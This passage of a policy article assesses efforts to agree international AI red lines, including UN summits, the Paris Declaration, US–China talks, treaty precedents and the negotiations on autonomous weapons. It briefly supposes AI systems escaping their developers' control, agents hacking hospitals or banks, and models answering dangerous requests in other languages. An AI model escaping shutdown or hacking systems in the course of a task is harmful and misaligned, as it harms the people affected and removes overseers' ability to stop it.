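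Anthropic may not push hard for this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed with many of the proposals but pointed out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they threatened imminent catastrophe. However, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

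Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the objection about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still say no, in which case Amodei's argument has to rest on his other two reasons. One is that he believes safe development is possible, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise reverses the burden of proof in a conditional halt, because the company may continue until the evidence convinces it that it can't develop AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Anthropic would notice this in time.

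## How an international agreement could be reached, and how far it has got

A red line and a general halt both depend on rival governments signing the same text. The call's organisers have suggested several venues where governments might do that, and a timetable that runs to the end of 2026.

### The routes

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests that a group of willing countries first promote the idea in the G7, the G20 and BRICS (the bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China). By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or ministers from the willing countries would start negotiations themselves. The organisers also cite the understanding between the United States and China on nuclear launches, which suggests that the two countries could make a wider deal alone.

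| Route | What it could bind | Whom it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Nobody directly, but it can open talks on a treaty | Nobody at the vote, though states that lose it can boycott the talks |
| Ministerial statement by willing states | Nobody at first, and later only the states that join the treaty | Every state that stays away |
| G7 agreement | Seven governments politically, and companies that volunteer | China and almost all developing countries |
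| US–China deal | The two governments that oversee most leading developers | Everyone else, including Britain and the EU |

A General Assembly resolution can start treaty talks quickly because no state can veto it. In December 2016 the assembly voted to open talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted it the following July. But the nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and none has joined. Similarly, a large majority of states could adopt an AI treaty banning something that only the states outside it can build.

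A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the danger and require only two governments to agree. But it would be easy to abandon, since a president can usually drop a predecessor's informal understanding. Other countries would also have no say in its terms and no right to check compliance.

A G7 red line could build on the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that came out of the group's Hiroshima process in 2023. France, which holds the G7 presidency until 31 December 2026, named AI safety as a priority. The United States takes over in January 2027, which will probably make a G7 red line less likely.

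### A treaty with the producers and a treaty without them

The organisers cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as evidence that governments can agree on hard problems. The two treaties came about in very different ways.

In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Only 28 months later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States, Japan and the main European producers all signed. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had begun supporting international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and limits in the United States alone would have helped its foreign competitors.

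The Montreal Protocol began as a promise to halve CFC production and consumption over about a decade, and governments later tightened it into a ban. Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to a fund to help pay for the switch to other chemicals.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had conclusively shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so supporters of red lines can fairly cite it as a case in which regulators did not wait for proof of harm. But CFCs were a product that inspectors could count, made by a few firms, and nobody expected them to decide the balance of power. A cap on large training runs would resemble the Montreal limits more closely than most of the campaign's red lines would.

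The Mine Ban Treaty came about after members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, could agree in May 1996 only on tighter rules for landmines, not a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban, and 122 of them did. The negotiators had agreed that a two-thirds majority could decide. They refused an American request for an exception in Korea, and the United States did not sign, nor did Russia, China or India.

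Members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, so a treaty can achieve a good deal without the largest military powers. But such a treaty is less stable among countries that border one of those powers. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack.

The Ottawa path is weaker for AI because a country gives up little by promising not to build a system it could not build anyway. But such countries do have customers. At a summit in November, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This resembles Montreal's trade rule, and a large enough coalition could use it to impose red lines on what American and Chinese companies release. The coalition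 would have much less influence over what those companies build and use at home.

### The campaign's calendar

The organisers wanted states to endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Their account of the year lists a workshop they held in Delhi during the summit, but no endorsement by states, which they would have had good reason to announce.

They also hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, would end with a document setting out clear and verifiable lines. When Secretary-General António Guterres looked back on the dialogue in November, he pointed to attendance. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion about AI before. On the same day he asked states to begin discussing a common framework,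 which strongly suggests that they had not agreed on red lines in Geneva.

Another step partly happened. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on safety and loss of control before the General Assembly's September debate, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. The organisers had wanted a brief that identified verifiable red lines, so that diplomats could start from the scientists' wording, though states would still have had to adopt that wording.

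On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also called for red lines. This gave the campaign a senior ally, but he can only urge states to act.

The most specific proposal that month came from a company. At the Security Council on 23 September, Amodei called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share what works.

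Later that week the United States and China announced an AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes talks scheduled for November and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Neither is a red line, but the channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was under attack.

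The French presidency's main result was the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), in which nine heads of state and government and nine companies promised common evaluation methods, incident reporting and protected channels for whistleblowers. Only four of the nine leaders came from G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France and Japan), and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government supported his Paris Call.

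One promise in the Paris text comes close to the campaign's red line on termination. Developers commit to building "fail-safe" ways of stopping any model operations "within their control", even when they are still training the model or use it only in-house. But they do not promise to avoid building a system they cannot shut down. The words "within their control" also exclude the worst cases, a model that has escaped and one whose weights anyone can download.

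The text is mostly about producing evidence. The signatories agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format and to use common tests, but they don't say which result would oblige a developer to stop. Common tests are progress towards a red line because they would make one easier to apply. For now, a developer could keep every promise about evaluation and still release a model with alarming results.

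### Bridgetown and the end-of-2026 deadline

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. At the close he announced a milder call for states to "begin discussions".

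The proposed framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that need it. None of these is a prohibition, though states could add prohibitions. The summit's organisers were not seeking a treaty or binding rules. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, and reported that the summit would exclude military AI.

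The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that machines which take lives without human control were "morally repugnant", and again asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Cần lập rào chắn an toàn cho AI*, he also called connecting AI to nuclear command a recipe for disaster. Both uses of AI are among the campaign's example red lines, but Guterres was asking governments to act, in an open debate, rather than reporting that they had.

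His timetable makes the call's deadline look unreachable. If states met his schedule exactly, they would have a framework in November 2027, almost 11 months late, and it might not forbid anything. The organisers' more modest target is still possible in principle, because one government could start a General Assembly resolution by submitting a draft before the end of December. A draft would meet the target as worded, but it would not bring an operational red line with "robust enforcement mechanisms" much closer. Guterres also leaves office at the end of the year. He said he would recommend the subject to his successor, who may have other priorities.

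### The American position

President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He expects the technology to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and believes the United States leads China by at least a year. On that view, any rule that slows every country equally would hurt the leader most, and he suspects other countries want that.

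Trump doesn't reject every limit on AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI), he said in November that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that people had to be careful with it. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) also reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails".

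Trump's argument is strong against a general halt, which would freeze the leader's advantage or let a cheating rival take the lead, but much weaker against a ban on something the United States doesn't want to do. He seems to object to "globalist" control mainly because of who would write and enforce the rules. That leaves room for a bilateral red line, but very little for the inspection body that the campaign wants.

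His domestic alternative is voluntary. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The accord has one advantage over the Paris text, which is that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. They were not among the companies that signed in Paris on 9 November. But the accord sets no red lines, no court can enforce it, and it does not include Chinese developers.

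The closest the US and China have come to a new red line was at the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the presidents agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

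These are two different rules. The first would require a person's involvement every time a drone picked a target. The second would let a drone attack a truck on its own, as long as nobody counted the attack as a major action. Bessent then summarised the agreement using only the narrower rule, that no major operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks, so those statements can't be used to check which rule the two sides agreed to. By 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

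The unwritten agreement may still be worth something. The 2024 understanding on nuclear launches was also brief, and inspectors could not check it, but it gave officials in both countries a position to defend. However, each side can describe an unwritten agreement as it likes, so it falls well short of the "clear and verifiable" lines in the call.

### What poorer countries are asking for

Many governments in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean) have different worries about AI. Some fear that they will not get it, or that the versions they get will work badly. A member of the UN's scientific panel said in Bridgetown that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. This means a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language. Testing in local languages therefore matters for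 red lines as well as for fairness.

Low-income countries are also less equipped to respond to incidents. They have six incident-response teams, while high-income countries have about 500, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors. Delegates in Geneva also discussed sharing computing power within regions.

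A government with these needs has little reason to negotiate a ban on self-improving AI, which no laboratory in its territory could violate. But it might well agree to one in exchange for something else, as China and India did when the Montreal Protocol's members offered to pay. The campaign's published steps include no such offer, and adding one would probably win more votes in the General Assembly than listing more dangers would.

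Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, suggested a different bargain. When asked, she agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed an off switch for foreign models. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Her version of the termination principle is easier to test than the campaign's, because a buyer can press the switch and see whether the service stops. But the switch would protect only the buyer, because the model would keep running everywhere else.

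The Global South as a whole does not care less about prohibitions either. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in November.

### The test in Geneva

The organisers say red lines are feasible because they are the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. The best available test of that claim is the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. These weapons are among the campaign's ten examples and its six shared domains. Diplomats had been discussing them for more than a decade.

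Conditions for an agreement on autonomous weapons looked good after a group of government experts reached consensus in early September on the elements of a possible instrument, although they left open whether it would be legally binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Campaigners wanted members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had failed to ban landmines, to spend one year negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out their request for bans on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest.

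About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and that negotiators argued for hours over a few words before finishing after four in the morning on 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. Bessent had announced the agreement on human involvement in military decisions on 20 November.

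The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Support for a less formal effort had also fallen. In February, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain on military AI signed a set of non-binding principles, and the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed an earlier document, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves when their adversaries don't.

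The claim about a common denominator therefore needs qualifying. Rivals can agree to forbid what none of them wants to do, such as letting a machine start a nuclear war, but they could not agree on a binding rule about weapons some of them are already building, even after experts had settled much of its content. Clearer wording would not have solved this problem, which also affects the campaign's red line on self-improvement.

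In the organisers' defence, the consensus rule made support look weaker than it was. The convention has 128 members, so if the 100 supporters all belonged to it, they would have had 78 per cent of the votes, more than the two-thirds that the landmine negotiators needed. The test also concerned weapons, and governments may find it easier to restrain companies than their own armies.

Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, like the one Canada began in 1996 to ban landmines. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want autonomous drones, supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). But Russia would presumably stay out of a treaty reached this way, and Ukraine would then have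 to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had not, as Finland and Poland did before they left the landmine ban.
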